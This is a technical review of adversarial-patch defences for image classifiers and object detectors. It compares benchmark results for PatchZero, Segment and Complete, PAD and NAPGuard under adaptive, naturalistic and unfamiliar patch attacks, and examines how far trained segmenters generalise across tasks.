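The RESISC-45 result also shows that an adaptive attacker needs to expose only a small part of a patch. PatchZero's mask still covered 98.8% of patch pixels under adaptive attack, but accuracy was 10.8 points below the 87.2% possible with a perfect mask. If the missing 1.2% came from patches the segmenter missed entirely, only 1.2% of the images would have been exposed, too few to explain the loss.

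In most of the images where the attack succeeded, the segmenter must therefore have covered most of the patch. Dividing 1.2 by 10.8 suggests that the exposed part averaged no more than about a ninth of the patch, if both measurements cover the same images. The pixels an attacker keeps visible are not random, and they can do much more harm than you would expect from the overlap score.

### Why two tests of Segment and Complete disagree

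In their adaptive tests, Zheng and colleagues found Segment and Complete easy to bypass and PAD largely unaffected. They report these results only in charts comparing each defence under ordinary and adaptive attack, so it is hard to tell exactly how far each defence's performance fell.

According to their supplement, Zheng and colleagues replicated the original adaptive attack for each of the five defences whose makers had published one, including Segment and Complete. A cleverer attack is therefore unlikely to explain why their results disagree with those of Liu and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues probably kept the benchmark's usual settings otherwise, in which case the two tests differed in the following ways.

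| | Liu and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Made for one image and one position | One pattern for all images, with a smoothness term |
| Placement | One, at a random position | One on every person |
| Objective | Raise the detector's whole training loss | Lower its confidence in people |
| Images | COCO and xView, all classes | INRIA and COCO, people only |
| Score | mAP over all classes | AP for people |

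No published experiment changes these conditions one at a time, so any explanation is an inference. The difference in patch texture seems the most likely cause. Segment and Complete restored only half of the lost AP in the benchmark even when the attacker ignored it, so its segmenter already handled these patches poorly without an adaptive attack. The attack used in self adversarial training could choose any pixel values, so it could have produced smooth patches like these. But nothing rewarded smoothness, so it probably kept finding noisy patterns, and the segmenter learned to recognise those.

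The patch's placement and objective may add to the effect. A patch in a random corner has to evade the segmenter while disrupting detections all over the image, most of them far from the patch. A patch on someone's chest also has to evade the segmenter, but it only has to suppress the detection of that person, so the attacker has more freedom to choose a pattern that the segmenter misses.

Universal patches don't help explain the disagreement, because they are weaker than image-specific ones and should have made the benchmark easier for Segment and Complete.

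Segment and Complete's benefit hardly changed when Zheng and colleagues varied the number of patches under non-adaptive attack. It raised YOLOv3's AP by 29.7, 28.7 and 30.2 points with one, two and three patches respectively. Extra patches could have weakened the defence, because shape completion assumes one patch per image, and a photograph of several people breaks that assumption. Zheng and colleagues may have avoided this failure by using the version that keeps the segmenter's own marks as well as the completed squares. An adaptive attacker might still exploit extra patches, but nothing in this result suggests that they were the main problem.

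Both findings can therefore be correct. Liu and colleagues showed that their defence resists one kind of patch, even when the attacker knows about it, while Zheng and colleagues showed that it fails against another kind that is closer to what someone would wear to hide from a camera.

### Is PAD robust, or only hard to attack?

PAD's good result has a different weakness, which is that Zheng and colleagues couldn't optimise the patch directly against PAD. They could for Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard, by calculating gradients through the defence, but PAD relies on the Segment Anything Model, a large general-purpose segmentation network. Instead, they constrained the patch to match its surroundings in content and appearance, reasoning that PAD looks for regions that don't.

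This is a much less direct attack. Xu and colleagues attacked PatchZero with an approximation method from a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who warned in its title that obfuscated gradients give "a false sense of security". The Segment Anything Model is a neural network, so someone might find a usable approximation for PAD, as attackers did for the thresholds in Segment and Complete and PatchZero.

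PAD's slowness also makes attacks on it slow to develop. At 30 seconds an image, running it once on 1,000 photographs takes more than eight hours. Making a universal patch takes many such passes, and a hundred would take about five weeks on one machine. Some of PAD's apparent resistance may therefore be due to limited testing.

One argument that the resistance is real is that a patch may have to stand out from its surroundings to fool the detector. If so, making it blend in will weaken the attack, whatever method the attacker uses. Zheng and colleagues argue similarly that a patch becomes less harmful when the attacker suppresses the strong internal activity that Zmask looks for or the high entropy that Jedi looks for. The benchmark gives some support to this trade-off, since undefended detectors kept more than 70% AP against patches made to look like ordinary dogs.

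The trade-off would make an attack on PAD harder but wouldn't rule one out, because the attacker only needs a patch that blends in enough and still does some damage. The evidence so far is that one indirect attack failed, which is a weaker sign of robustness than a failed direct attack would be.

Randomness can make a defence look more robust than it is if the attack used to test it is too weak. Zheng and colleagues found DIFFender less susceptible to adaptive attack than NutNet. They attribute this to its diffusion model, which gives a slightly different result on every run, making the patch harder to optimise. But an attacker with enough computing power can average over many runs. Ma and colleagues claim that DisPatch is strongly robust, but it also uses a diffusion model, so the strength of their attack matters as much as the score.

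Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that no patch within stated limits, such as a maximum size and number, can defeat them in a specified way. This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows how the defence works. Zheng and colleagues tested two certified defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, using a single T-SEA patch against YOLOv3. DetectorGuard had an AP of 68.50% and ObjectSeeker 69.16%, compared with 87.42% for NutNet and 61.92% for Segment and Complete. These scores measure performance against one attack, and the proofs may guarantee less. ObjectSeeker also has to try every possible patch location, so the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches.

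## What happens when a patch looks unlike those in training?

PatchZero and Segment and Complete both learn what a patch looks like from examples, so their usefulness depends on how well they recognise patches made in other ways. In 2022, the papers introducing the two defences reported that they recognised such patches well. But in 2025, Zheng and colleagues found patches that Segment and Complete almost never masked.

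### Other shapes and fainter patches

Liu and colleagues trained their segmenter only on squares, then tested the full defence against adaptive attacks using rectangles, circles, diamonds, triangles and ellipses of the same area. The defence combined the completed squares with the areas the segmenter itself had marked. They report that it was strongly robust to all five shapes, although the caption to their chart mentions only rectangles, circles and ellipses.

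Shape completion searches for squares, but its published rule also allows it to cover a circular patch. A circle with the same area as a 100×100 square is about 113 pixels across. If the segmenter marks the circle perfectly, the distance between the segmenter's mask and the best-placed 100×100 square is 0.18 of the square's area. For a 125×125 square around the circle, it is 0.36. Both values are below 0.37, the tolerance at the second step, so the search stops there. The final mask covers the whole circle, but it is about 140 pixels across and has roughly twice the circle's area, so it also hides some of the surrounding scene.

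Xu and colleagues also trained a version of PatchZero only on square patches. They tested it on Dynamic APRICOT, a dataset with diamond, octagonal and rectangular patches. The attack reduced the mAP of a Faster R-CNN from 27.33% to zero, and PatchZero raised it to 20.67%, about three quarters of the original score, without lowering the score on clean images. They give no result for square patches on the same images, so it's unclear how much of the remaining loss is due to shape. Some of it probably comes from objects hidden under the patches.

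An attacker can also make a patch fainter by limiting how far each pixel may change. Liu and colleagues trained on patches with no effective limit, then tested stricter limits on xView. The defence became less effective as the patches faded, but the detector still performed clearly better with it than without it. These attacks were fairly mild, though, because they took 200 steps, each a 200th of the allowed change, so a pixel could reach its limit only if every step moved it in the same direction. In the main tests, the steps together could cover the limit twice. Liu and colleagues suggest training on fainter patches if an attacker is likely to use them.

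### Other attack methods

Liu and colleagues next tried two attacks not used in training, DPatch and MIM. DPatch is an early patch attack on object detectors. MIM is close to the projected gradient descent used in training, but it moves each pixel according to a running average of past gradients instead of only the latest one. Under adaptive versions of both attacks, Segment and Complete kept mAP above 40% on COCO and above 21% on xView.

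These attacks were new to the segmenter, but their patches may not have looked very different from those in training. MIM and the training attack both follow the gradients of a detector's loss, and neither has a term that makes a patch smooth, printable or natural-looking. With 100×100 patches on COCO, MIM lowered the undefended detector's mAP to 14.2%, almost the same as the 14.4% for the training attack, though similar damage doesn't prove that the patches looked alike.

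In a more systematic test on ImageNet classification, Xu and colleagues trained PatchZero on one of three attacks and tested it on all three. None of the attacks was designed to fool the segmenter. The first was projected gradient descent (PGD), and the second was AutoPGD, a close variant that adjusts the step size automatically and uses a refined objective. The third, by Carlini and Wagner, favours smaller changes to the image. The table gives the classifier's accuracy.

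| Training attack | Tested on PGD | Tested on AutoPGD | Tested on Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.07% | 80.18% | 71.67% |
| AutoPGD | 81.07% | 81.13% | 66.97% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 80.71% | 80.72% | 77.41% |

Switching between PGD and AutoPGD patches from training to testing changes accuracy by less than a point, which fits Xu and colleagues' description of such losses as small. Their description fits the Carlini-Wagner attack less well. Accuracy under that attack is 49.57% with no defence and 81.37% with a perfect mask. Training on Carlini-Wagner patches recovers about 88% of the difference, while training on AutoPGD patches recovers only 55%.

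Transfer also works better from Carlini-Wagner patches to the other two attacks than in reverse. A segmenter trained on Carlini-Wagner patches loses less than half a point on the others. Xu and colleagues think this is because PGD and AutoPGD patches stand out more from natural images, so a network that can find subtle patches will also find obvious ones. Carlini-Wagner was the weakest of the three attacks against an undefended classifier, so the attack that does the most damage isn't necessarily the best one to train on.

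### Patches that Segment and Complete missed

Zheng and colleagues tested Segment and Complete with its original weights on several newer kinds of patch. Two of them are naturalistic. GNAP patches come from a generative adversarial network, a model that turns a list of numbers, *z*, into a realistic picture. The attacker leaves the generator *G* unchanged and searches for the list whose picture best hides people from the detector:

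$$\hat{z} = \arg\min_z \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(A(x, G(z), t)),\, y)\big]$$

The other symbols have the same meaning as in the benchmark's general attack. Because the attacker can't set the pixels directly, the patch still looks like a dog. DM-NAP works similarly but uses the diffusion model Stable Diffusion, and its patches look like a Pomeranian.

The table gives AP for people, averaged over the benchmark's detectors. These are hiding attacks, so higher is better.

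| Attack | No defence | Segment and Complete | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard | PAD | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.57% | 48.79% | 56.30% | 79.21% | 73.55% | 68.03% |
| TC-EGA | 44.41% | 58.75% | 64.32% | 68.20% | 72.78% | 80.16% |
| AdvPatch | 33.89% | 52.37% | 57.34% | 74.36% | 68.36% | 72.32% |
| GNAP | 73.48% | 73.47% | 75.48% | 81.26% | 83.15% | 80.50% |
| DM-NAP | 71.23% | 71.42% | 72.16% | 74.01% | 84.59% | 81.32% |

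Segment and Complete made no difference on GNAP and almost none on DM-NAP, both of which are naturalistic patches. Its masks had an overlap (SmIoU) of 0.07% with the GNAP patches, so it missed them almost entirely. But naturalistic patches also do much less damage than conventional ones. An undefended detector scored higher against GNAP than a detector with Segment and Complete did against any of the three conventional attacks.

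NAPGuard, which was designed for naturalistic patches, gained only 7.78 points on GNAP and 2.78 on DM-NAP. Wu and colleagues had reported an average improvement of 60.24 points over earlier methods, but that figure measured how well it located naturalistic patches in their own dataset, not how well it restored detections. NAPGuard was also much less accurate at locating patches in the benchmark, where Zheng and colleagues measured an overlap of 10.59% on GNAP and 35.01% on DM-NAP, compared with 77.18% on T-SEA, the attack behind most of its training images.

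Segment and Complete did worst against a conventional patch, AdvCloak. This patch is meant to be worn, and its attacker warps the pattern during optimisation to imitate the way cloth bends. With Segment and Complete in place, the detector reached only 4.17% AP. Zheng and colleagues don't report the detector's score without a defence, but Segment and Complete can't have added more than about four points. AdvCloak was also the hardest patch for every other defence in the same comparison. NutNet did best against it, at 64.14% AP.

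Segment and Complete's preference for squares doesn't seem to explain its poor result on AdvCloak's rectangular patches. In the same comparison, it scored 48.89% on square T-SEA patches, 40.42% on circular patches, 52.36% on dog-shaped patches and 54.2% on cartoon patterns. Each shape came from a different attack, so these figures can't isolate the effect of shape, but they don't suggest that irregular shapes are especially difficult.

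A higher AP indicates a better defence against hiding attacks, but one caption in the supplement to this comparison says the reverse. The supplement's text describes PAD and NutNet, which have the highest scores, as consistently robust. NAPGuard's lowest score by far, 52.21%, was on the rectangular AdvCloak. On the circular, dog-shaped and cartoon patches it scored between 74% and 77%, only slightly below its 78.54% on squares. The supplement therefore also needs correcting where it says that NAPGuard does worse on irregular shapes than on squares and rectangles because it draws rectangular boxes.

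### Why the earlier and later results differ

The most likely explanation is that the attacks described as unseen in 2022 produced much the same kind of patch as the training attacks, while the later ones did not. This is an inference, since no published test has compared the two groups of patches directly. *PAD* (2024), which introduced the defence of that name, distinguishes localized noise, printable patches and naturalistic patches. PGD, MIM and DPatch, as Liu and colleagues used them, all produce localized noise.

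Projected gradient descent usually produces grainy patches, while many later attacks penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. In a black and white checkerboard that changes at every pixel, the penalty applies to every neighbouring pair, but with 10-pixel blocks it applies to only about a tenth of them. The penalty therefore favours patches with larger areas of similar colour, which a network that has learned to recognise grain could easily miss. Naturalistic patches look even less like noise, because a generator determines most of their appearance.

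The PatchZero transfer table fits this account, since training on conspicuous patches was least effective against the subtlest attack. Zheng and colleagues also note that attackers now optimise most patches with a smoothness term.

Smoothness alone can't explain the results, though. AdvPatch patches are smoothed and limited to printable colours, yet Segment and Complete gained 18 points on them, more than on T-SEA. The other differences from the 2022 tests, such as placing a patch on every person, could also have contributed to the result on AdvCloak.

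Accuracy on familiar patches can also be a poor guide to which of two simpler patch detectors will work better on unfamiliar ones. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, trained classifiers to decide whether an image contains a patch, without locating it. They trained each classifier on clean images and images carrying one patch design, then tested it on the same design or on others. On COCO, classifiers using features from VGG16, a convolutional network, were 97–100% accurate on familiar designs. Classifiers using features from a vision transformer were usually less accurate on familiar designs, but did better than the VGG16 ones on designs absent from training.

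### What retraining changed

If Segment and Complete failed because of the patches it was trained on, training it on different ones should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on their APDE dataset, using 60% of the images for training and 40% for testing. They left AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, another patch for clothing, out of the training set. In their supplement, they repeat the test with two smaller datasets, APRICOT and GAP. The table gives AP for people under non-adaptive attack.

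| Defence and training data | AdvCloak | AdvTshirt |
|---|---|---|
| Segment and Complete, original | 4.17% | 34.27% |
| Segment and Complete, GAP | 63.19% | 45.06% |
| Segment and Complete, APDE | 71.29% | 64.47% |
| Ad-YOLO, original | 18.29% | 8.19% |
| Ad-YOLO, APRICOT | 14.43% | 17.31% |
| Ad-YOLO, GAP | 21.04% | 29.83% |
| Ad-YOLO, APDE | 22.36% | 37.53% |
| NAPGuard, original (GAP) | 52.21% | 50.21% |
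| NAPGuard, APRICOT | 43.85% | 41.27% |
| NAPGuard, APDE | 73.16% | 70.89% |

After retraining, Segment and Complete's score on AdvCloak rose by 67 points, although it had never trained on AdvCloak. Its U-Net could therefore find such patches, but its original training had not taught it to. In the example images, the retrained segmenter also covers T-SEA and AdvTshirt patches more completely than the original did.

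Zheng and colleagues credit the improvement to the variety of patches in APDE. That seems right for AdvTshirt, where Segment and Complete gained only 11 points from training on GAP, compared with 30 from APDE. On AdvCloak, however, it gained 59 points from GAP and 67 from APDE, even though nearly all of GAP's training images carry T-SEA patches. Replacing unconstrained noise with patches designed to hide people seems to have mattered much more there than adding variety.

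The new datasets also contain different scenes. GAP and APDE both use photographs of people from the same sources as the test images, while Liu and colleagues used general COCO photographs. Some of the gain may come from this closer match to the test images. Zheng and colleagues don't say whether they kept the same photographs out of training for every patch type. If they didn't, a retrained defence could have seen some of the test scenes with other patches in them.

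Training on APRICOT made NAPGuard worse on both patches, by eight or nine points. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that APRICOT doesn't generalise well. It is small, and its patches are appearing attacks, so they are a poor model for a pattern that hides its wearer. However, the same dataset raised Ad-YOLO's score on AdvTshirt by nine points.

Ad-YOLO gained only four points on AdvCloak even with the largest dataset, so better data isn't always enough. Wu and colleagues think that having to learn ordinary classes too makes it harder for a model to learn patches. The results are consistent with that view but don't test it directly.

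*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses* reports an average improvement of 15.09 points across three defences and seven attacks. The gain is 9.6 points for the five attacks that were also in the training set and 28.7 for the two that were not, mainly because the original scores on those two were so low. Excluding Segment and Complete's result on AdvCloak alone lowers the overall average to 12.5 points. Zheng and colleagues report no adaptive attacks on the retrained defences, so an attacker who knows about the new training might still find a way past them.

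### Fine detail or unfamiliar data?

Zheng and colleagues argue that defences miss naturalistic patches mainly because these patches come from a different data distribution, meaning that as a group they look different from the patches in the training data. Wu and colleagues had earlier attributed the misses to the patches' fine detail, which resembles that of ordinary images.

The finding that naturalistic and conventional patches differ little in fine detail counts against Wu and colleagues' account but doesn't rule it out. The comparison measures only the overall strength of each frequency, not where the detail lies in the image or how it is arranged, so two patches with similar measurements can still look very different to a segmenter.

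To test their own explanation, Zheng and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), a measure that researchers usually use to judge image generators. It passes two sets of images through a recognition network called Inception, then compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the resulting features:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

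Tr means the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Two sets with the same mean and covariance have a distance of zero, and a larger distance means the sets are less similar.

For patches optimised against Faster R-CNN, the distances between T-SEA, TC-EGA and AdvPatch ranged from 57 to 75, while the naturalistic patches were 149 to 173 away from these three. The pattern was similar but weaker for patches made against DDETR, the benchmark's transformer-based detector. On Faster R-CNN, the naturalistic patches were also further from clean images than the conventional patches were, so a patch that looks natural to a person isn't necessarily close to ordinary photographs on this measure.

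YOLOv2 was an exception, with the conventional TC-EGA at a distance of 163 from T-SEA and the naturalistic GNAP at only 90. Zheng and colleagues see this as further support, because the unusual TC-EGA patches also evaded defences well. On YOLOv2, NAPGuard scored 72.87% against T-SEA but only 47.48% against TC-EGA. The exception suggests that being unlike the training patches can matter more than looking natural.

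GNAP is harder to fit into this account. On YOLOv2 it was closer to T-SEA than TC-EGA was, so it should have been easier to find. But Segment and Complete's overlap with GNAP patches was only 0.07% over all the detectors together, so a good result on YOLOv2 is unlikely. GNAP may have been far from the noisy patches in Segment and Complete's own training set. Zheng and colleagues didn't measure that distance, because they compared the test patches only with one another and with clean images.

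The choice of FID may also have exaggerated the differences. FID relies on the Inception network, which is normally trained on ImageNet, a dataset that includes more than a hundred breeds of dog. Both kinds of naturalistic patch in this comparison are pictures of dogs, so their subject may account for some of their distance from the conventional patches.

Retraining provides better evidence, because the APDE training set included two naturalistic attacks, GNAP and DM-NAP. The retrained NAPGuard scored 85.42% on GNAP and 85.71% on DM-NAP, and between 85.10% and 86.31% on the three conventional attacks. Naturalistic patches were no longer a special weakness once the training data included them, as Zheng and colleagues' explanation predicts.

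The retrained Segment and Complete reached 76.86% on GNAP, nearly nine points below the retrained NAPGuard, even though both had trained on the same patches. There are no undefended scores for this smaller set of test images, but the original Segment and Complete had no effect on GNAP, so its 70.03% should be close to the undefended score. Against that baseline, the retrained Segment and Complete added 6.8 points, about 44% of the 15.4 points that the retrained NAPGuard added. The same rough method gives 47% for DM-NAP and 66–75% for the three conventional attacks.

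Naturalistic patches therefore seem to remain harder for this U-Net to find even when they are in the training data. Unfamiliar data explains much of the original failure, but the rest must come from the network's design or training procedure. Training on sharpened images and using boxes instead of pixel masks might each have helped NAPGuard here.

### Patches that imitate an object

A patch can also be unfamiliar because the attacker has a different goal. The NutNet paper, *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (2024), argues that most defences work against hiding attacks but not appearing attacks. A segmenter trained only on hiding patches may not recognise a patch that makes a detector report a person who isn't there, even though covering either kind of patch would remove its effect.

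Zheng and colleagues write that Ad-YOLO was the only defence that made results worse in the benchmark's test of appearing attacks, where a lower AP is better. That is correct for the average AP over the six detectors, which rose from 14.5% with no defence to 16.0% with Ad-YOLO and fell with every other defence.

This does not hold for each detector separately. Segment and Complete, DIFFender, Zmask and Jedi all raised the AP on SSD, with DIFFender raising it the most, from 2.99% to 12.58%. Zmask also raised it slightly on Mask R-CNN. Most of these increases started from a very low AP, because the attacker had optimised the patch against YOLOv2 and it rarely fooled SSD or Mask R-CNN. They still show that a defence can create false detections that the patch alone did not cause. An incomplete mask might do this by leaving a shape that looks more like a person than the whole patch did.

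Zheng and colleagues conclude that the attacker's goal is not the main factor in how well a defence works. Their results partly support this, because PAD, NutNet and NAPGuard did best against both hiding and appearing attacks. But they tested only one appearing patch. They left it out of the retraining data but don't report how the retrained defences performed against it. It is therefore unknown whether a segmenter trained on a wide range of hiding patches would also find patches that imitate a person.

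## How far, and why, is a masking model tied to the task it was trained for?

Task coupling is the drop in a masking model's performance when the base model, the data or the task differs from the one used in its training. A masking defence can be general in two ways. The method may suit many tasks, with a new segmenter trained for each, or one trained segmenter may work on many tasks without retraining. Most published claims of generality concern the method. There is less evidence about trained segmenters, but it suggests that they work fairly well with a new detector and much less well with new kinds of patch or image.

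### One method, several networks

Xu and colleagues call PatchZero a general defence because they applied it to image classification, object detection and video classification without retraining any of the protected models. An earlier version of their paper had "task-agnostic" in its title. But they seem to have trained a separate segmenter for each task. They don't say so outright, though they report different training batch sizes for classification (64), detection (16) and video (36).

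The training procedure also suggests that each task had its own segmenter. In the second stage, the attacker computes new patches through the base model at every step, so a shared segmenter would have to train against an image classifier, a detector and a video classifier together. Xu and colleagues don't describe doing this. They also protected a different classifier on each of their two image classification datasets, a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a DenseNet-121 on RESISC-45, so there were probably at least four segmenters.

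Liu and colleagues trained separate segmenters for COCO, xView and APRICOT. The APRICOT segmenter needed new settings as well as new weights. They trained it on random 500×500 crops of the photographs, with a patch in 60% of the crops, for 100 passes instead of five and with a starting learning rate ten times as high.

Both defences therefore work without retraining the base model, but neither paper shows that a developer can avoid making new patches and training a new segmenter.

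### What a patch inherits from its base model

A segmenter learns from example patches, and an attacker makes each patch by following the gradients of a particular model. If patches made against different models look different, a segmenter trained on one kind may miss the others.

The damage a patch does can be specific to one model. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested patches on networks that label every pixel of a street scene. A patch optimised against PIDNet-L lowered that network's score from 0.8996 to 0.7914 but had almost no effect on the others. The same was true of patches made against each of the other networks.

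This is only indirect evidence about segmenters, because a segmenter detects a patch by its resemblance to the patches in its training data, whether or not the patch fools any particular model. Two patches could exploit different weaknesses in two networks and still have the same grainy texture.

The base model may also affect what a patch looks like. In the example images from Xu and colleagues, non-adaptive patches against the video classifier have a grid-like pattern, while those against the object detector look almost random.

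However, the attacker's method seems to matter more. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023), which introduced the naturalistic DM-NAP attack, reports that its patches defeat Segment and Complete. It tentatively attributes this to the segmenter's training on noise. The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues supports that explanation, since retraining the same U-Net on other patches raised AP under the AdvCloak attack from 4% to 71%.

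### What *The Unseen Adversaries* tested

*The Unseen Adversaries* includes tests on unseen networks and on object detection, which measure how well the attack transfers. The paper's own patch detectors classify whole images, so they can't produce a mask. The paper therefore doesn't directly show how far a masking model is tied to its training task.

Kumar and Agarwal pasted each of ten existing patch designs onto 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from COCO. All ten designs had been optimised against the same three image classifiers, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet.

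The patch detector that performed best on unfamiliar designs combined features from a vision transformer with a simple classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent. On COCO, its average accuracy was about 97% on the one design it had trained on and 79.9% on the other nine. On ImageNet, it fell from about 97% to 76.9%. Every design came from the same three base models, so a patch detector can lose this much accuracy even when the base models stay the same. On COCO, average accuracy on the unfamiliar designs ranged from 73% to 86%, depending on which design the classifier had trained on.

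Kumar and Agarwal then tested the patches on models they were not made for. VGG-16's accuracy dropped from 78.30% to 46.45%, but a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, dropped only from 85.10% to 82.68%. The patches hide part of the picture from both networks, so this alone can't explain VGG-16's 32-point loss. The patches must have transferred to VGG-16, unlike those in the street-scene tests.

The results for object detection are weaker. The patches lowered the mAP of five detectors by 3.0 to 4.4 points, and Kumar and Agarwal conclude that the attack transfers from classification to detection. But they report no comparison with a plain square of the same size, which would also hide some objects. Adding random noise to the images lowered mAP by a further 13 to 18 points. They give no result for noise without a patch, so it isn't clear how much of that further fall is due to the patches.

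### Training against one base model

PatchZero's second training stage could tie a segmenter to its base model more closely than the first does. The attacker in this stage needs patches that get past the segmenter and still harm the base model, so the segmenter is trained only on the evasive patches that harm that model. A different detector might be vulnerable to evasive patches that were absent from training because they did not harm the original model.

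Xu and colleagues did not test a PatchZero segmenter in front of a second base model, so the size of this effect is unknown. But their ImageNet results show that the second training stage changes what the segmenter recognises. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under non-adaptive attacks, with a segmenter trained in the first stage only and with one trained in both.

| Attack | First stage only | Both stages | Perfect mask |
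|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.07% | 75.60% | 81.42% |
| AutoPGD | 81.13% | 76.80% | 81.34% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 77.41% | 74.24% | 81.37% |

Training against adaptive attacks lowered the score on ordinary patches by three to six points. The base model was the same throughout, so the drop comes from the change in training patches. A network last trained on patches designed to evade it seems to become slightly worse at finding ordinary ones. Mixing both kinds of patch in the second stage might reduce the drop, but Xu and colleagues don't report trying it.

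### Why self adversarial training loosens this tie

Segment and Complete's self adversarial training uses the patch that the segmenter labels worst, whether or not it would harm a detector. In the notation used earlier, any patch *P* with allowed pixel values satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(PS_\theta(A(x,l,P)),\,M\big) \;\le\; \max_{P'} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(PS_\theta(A(x,l,P')),\,M\big)$$

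The left side is the segmenter's error on a particular patch, and the right side is its error on the worst possible patch in the same place. A patch optimised against a video classifier or an unfamiliar detector is still among the patches the maximum covers. If training could make the right side small, the segmenter would label every such patch well, regardless of the model under attack.

Training doesn't get that far in practice. A 100×100 colour patch has 30,000 adjustable values, and 200 steps of gradient descent find a bad patch but probably not the worst one. The segmenter's failure on AdvCloak shows that the maximum was still large after training, at least for patches of that kind. Self adversarial training therefore removes the detector from the training objective, but it doesn't guarantee that the segmenter will handle patches made against every detector.

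The inequality also applies to one image *x* at a time, and the training loss averages over images from a single dataset. If those images all show everyday scenes, nothing in the formula limits the segmenter's error on an aerial photograph. Likewise, the clean-image term teaches the network to return an empty mask only on ordinary COCO photographs. The patches in the formula also have a fixed size and shape. Removing the detector from the objective therefore weakens one form of coupling but leaves the others unchanged.

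### Reusing one segmenter with other detectors

The best evidence against strong coupling comes from the supplement to *Segment and Complete*, where Liu and colleagues put the COCO segmenter in front of SSD, a one-stage detector, without retraining the segmenter. On clean images, SSD scored 44.5% mAP without the defence and 44.4% with it. Under attack with 100×100 patches, the defended SSD scored 38.8% mAP.

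SSD kept 87% of its clean score under adaptive attack. Faster R-CNN, the detector used to make the segmenter's first training patches, kept 90% with patches of the same size. With 125×125 patches, SSD kept 77% and Faster R-CNN 80%. The segmenter therefore worked almost as well with SSD, which had played no part in its training.

The results were similar for other attacks on SSD. The defence raised mAP from 10.4% to 38.5% under MIM, and from 16.9% to 39.1% under DPatch. In each case it recovered at least 80% of the mAP lost to the attack.

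In this test, the detector changed and nearly everything else stayed the same. The images came from COCO, the patches were squares of unconstrained noise, and the task was still object detection. The result supports Liu and colleagues' claim that the segmenter doesn't depend on a particular detector, but it is not evidence that the segmenter would work on another task.

Zheng and colleagues' benchmark covers a wider range of detectors. They used Segment and Complete's published weights with all 11, and the defence raised average AP on every one. The gains ranged from 9 points on YOLOv7, which the patches had harmed least, to 45 on YOLOv3.

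The segmenter showed no sign of an advantage on Faster R-CNN, the detector used in training, which suggests that it isn't closely tied to that detector. Faster R-CNN's AP rose from 46.37% to 65.78%, a gain of 19 points, while AP rose by 38.5 points for Mask R-CNN and by nearly 42 for DDETR, a transformer-based detector. These gains aren't strictly comparable, because the detectors started from different scores and the benchmark made new patches for each. The benchmark's large differences between attacks are harder to overcome than its differences between detectors.

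### Images the segmenter hasn't seen

A segmenter has to learn what both patches and clean pixels look like, and its examples of clean pixels all come from the training images. Training on COCO requires a network to separate patches from furniture, faces, grass and sky, but not to learn that rows of shipping containers or a dense car park seen from above are also harmless.

No one has published a test on xView of Segment and Complete's segmenter trained on COCO, although Liu and colleagues had everything needed to run one. The closest evidence is that NAPGuard loses a lot of accuracy on driving scenes. NAPGuard draws boxes instead of labelling pixels, but like the segmenter, it learns from examples.

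Smaller changes to the image can also reduce accuracy. Kumar and Agarwal added random noise to their test images but not to their training images. The accuracy of their patch detectors fell by two or three points on familiar patch designs and by five or six on unfamiliar ones. The noise left the scenes and patches the same, so these drops measure only sensitivity to image quality.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the gap between COCO and APRICOT may explain why their adversarially trained detector did slightly worse on APRICOT than the undefended one. The difference was a single photograph, though, so it may be due to chance.

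Infrared images are a more extreme case. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) extends DIFFender, which uses an image generator to find and repaint patches, to infrared cameras. The original version needed changes because its generator had been trained mostly on visible-light pictures, and because infrared patches have much weaker textures than colour ones. The extension uses ten examples to adapt the generator to infrared images, adds two new terms to the loss and tunes the system on eight attacked images.

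That is a modest amount of new data, but DIFFender starts with a generator trained on a very large and varied collection of pictures. A U-Net trained only on COCO would probably need more new data. It also takes three colour channels as input, and its training patches were full of strong colours that an infrared camera doesn't record.

PatchZero's scores on clean images suggest that some kinds of image are harder for the defence even after it has been trained on them. The defence lowered AP by 0.8 points on PASCAL VOC and accuracy by 0.14 points on ImageNet, with no measurable drop on RESISC-45 or the video dataset. A detector is probably more sensitive than a classifier to a few wrongly masked pixels, so these figures reflect the task as well as the images.

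### Resolution, patch size and shape

Training also fixes the scale at which a segmenter works. Liu and colleagues cropped and resized every COCO and xView training image to 500×500 pixels and used 100×100 patches, which cover 4% of the area. Resizing an image changes the texture that the segmenter has learned to recognise. For example, shrinking an image to half size by averaging each 2×2 block of pixels turns a black and white checkerboard that alternates at every pixel into a uniform grey.

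Patches in APRICOT can be much larger than the ones used in training. Its photographs have about 12 million pixels, and Liu and colleagues halved their width and height to save memory. A patch that fills 2% of the resized picture covers about 60,000 pixels. If it is square, it is about 245 pixels wide, nearly two and a half times the width of the training patches for COCO.

Shape completion has a fixed range too. Suppose that the true patch is a square with sides of *S* pixels, the segmenter marks it perfectly, and the largest size on the algorithm's list is *s*, smaller than *S*. An *s*×*s* square inside the patch contains *s*² marked pixels and leaves *S*² − *s*² outside. Divided by the square's area, its distance from the segmenter's mask is

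$$\frac{S^2 - s^2}{s^2} = \frac{S^2}{s^2} - 1$$

The algorithm never accepts a ratio above 0.994, so it finds nothing if *S* is more than about 1.41 times *s*. The COCO list stops at 125 pixels, so the limit is about 176 pixels. Shape completion with that list would return an empty mask for a 245-pixel patch even though the segmenter had found all of it. The version for unknown shapes would still cover the patch, because it keeps the pixels the segmenter marked.

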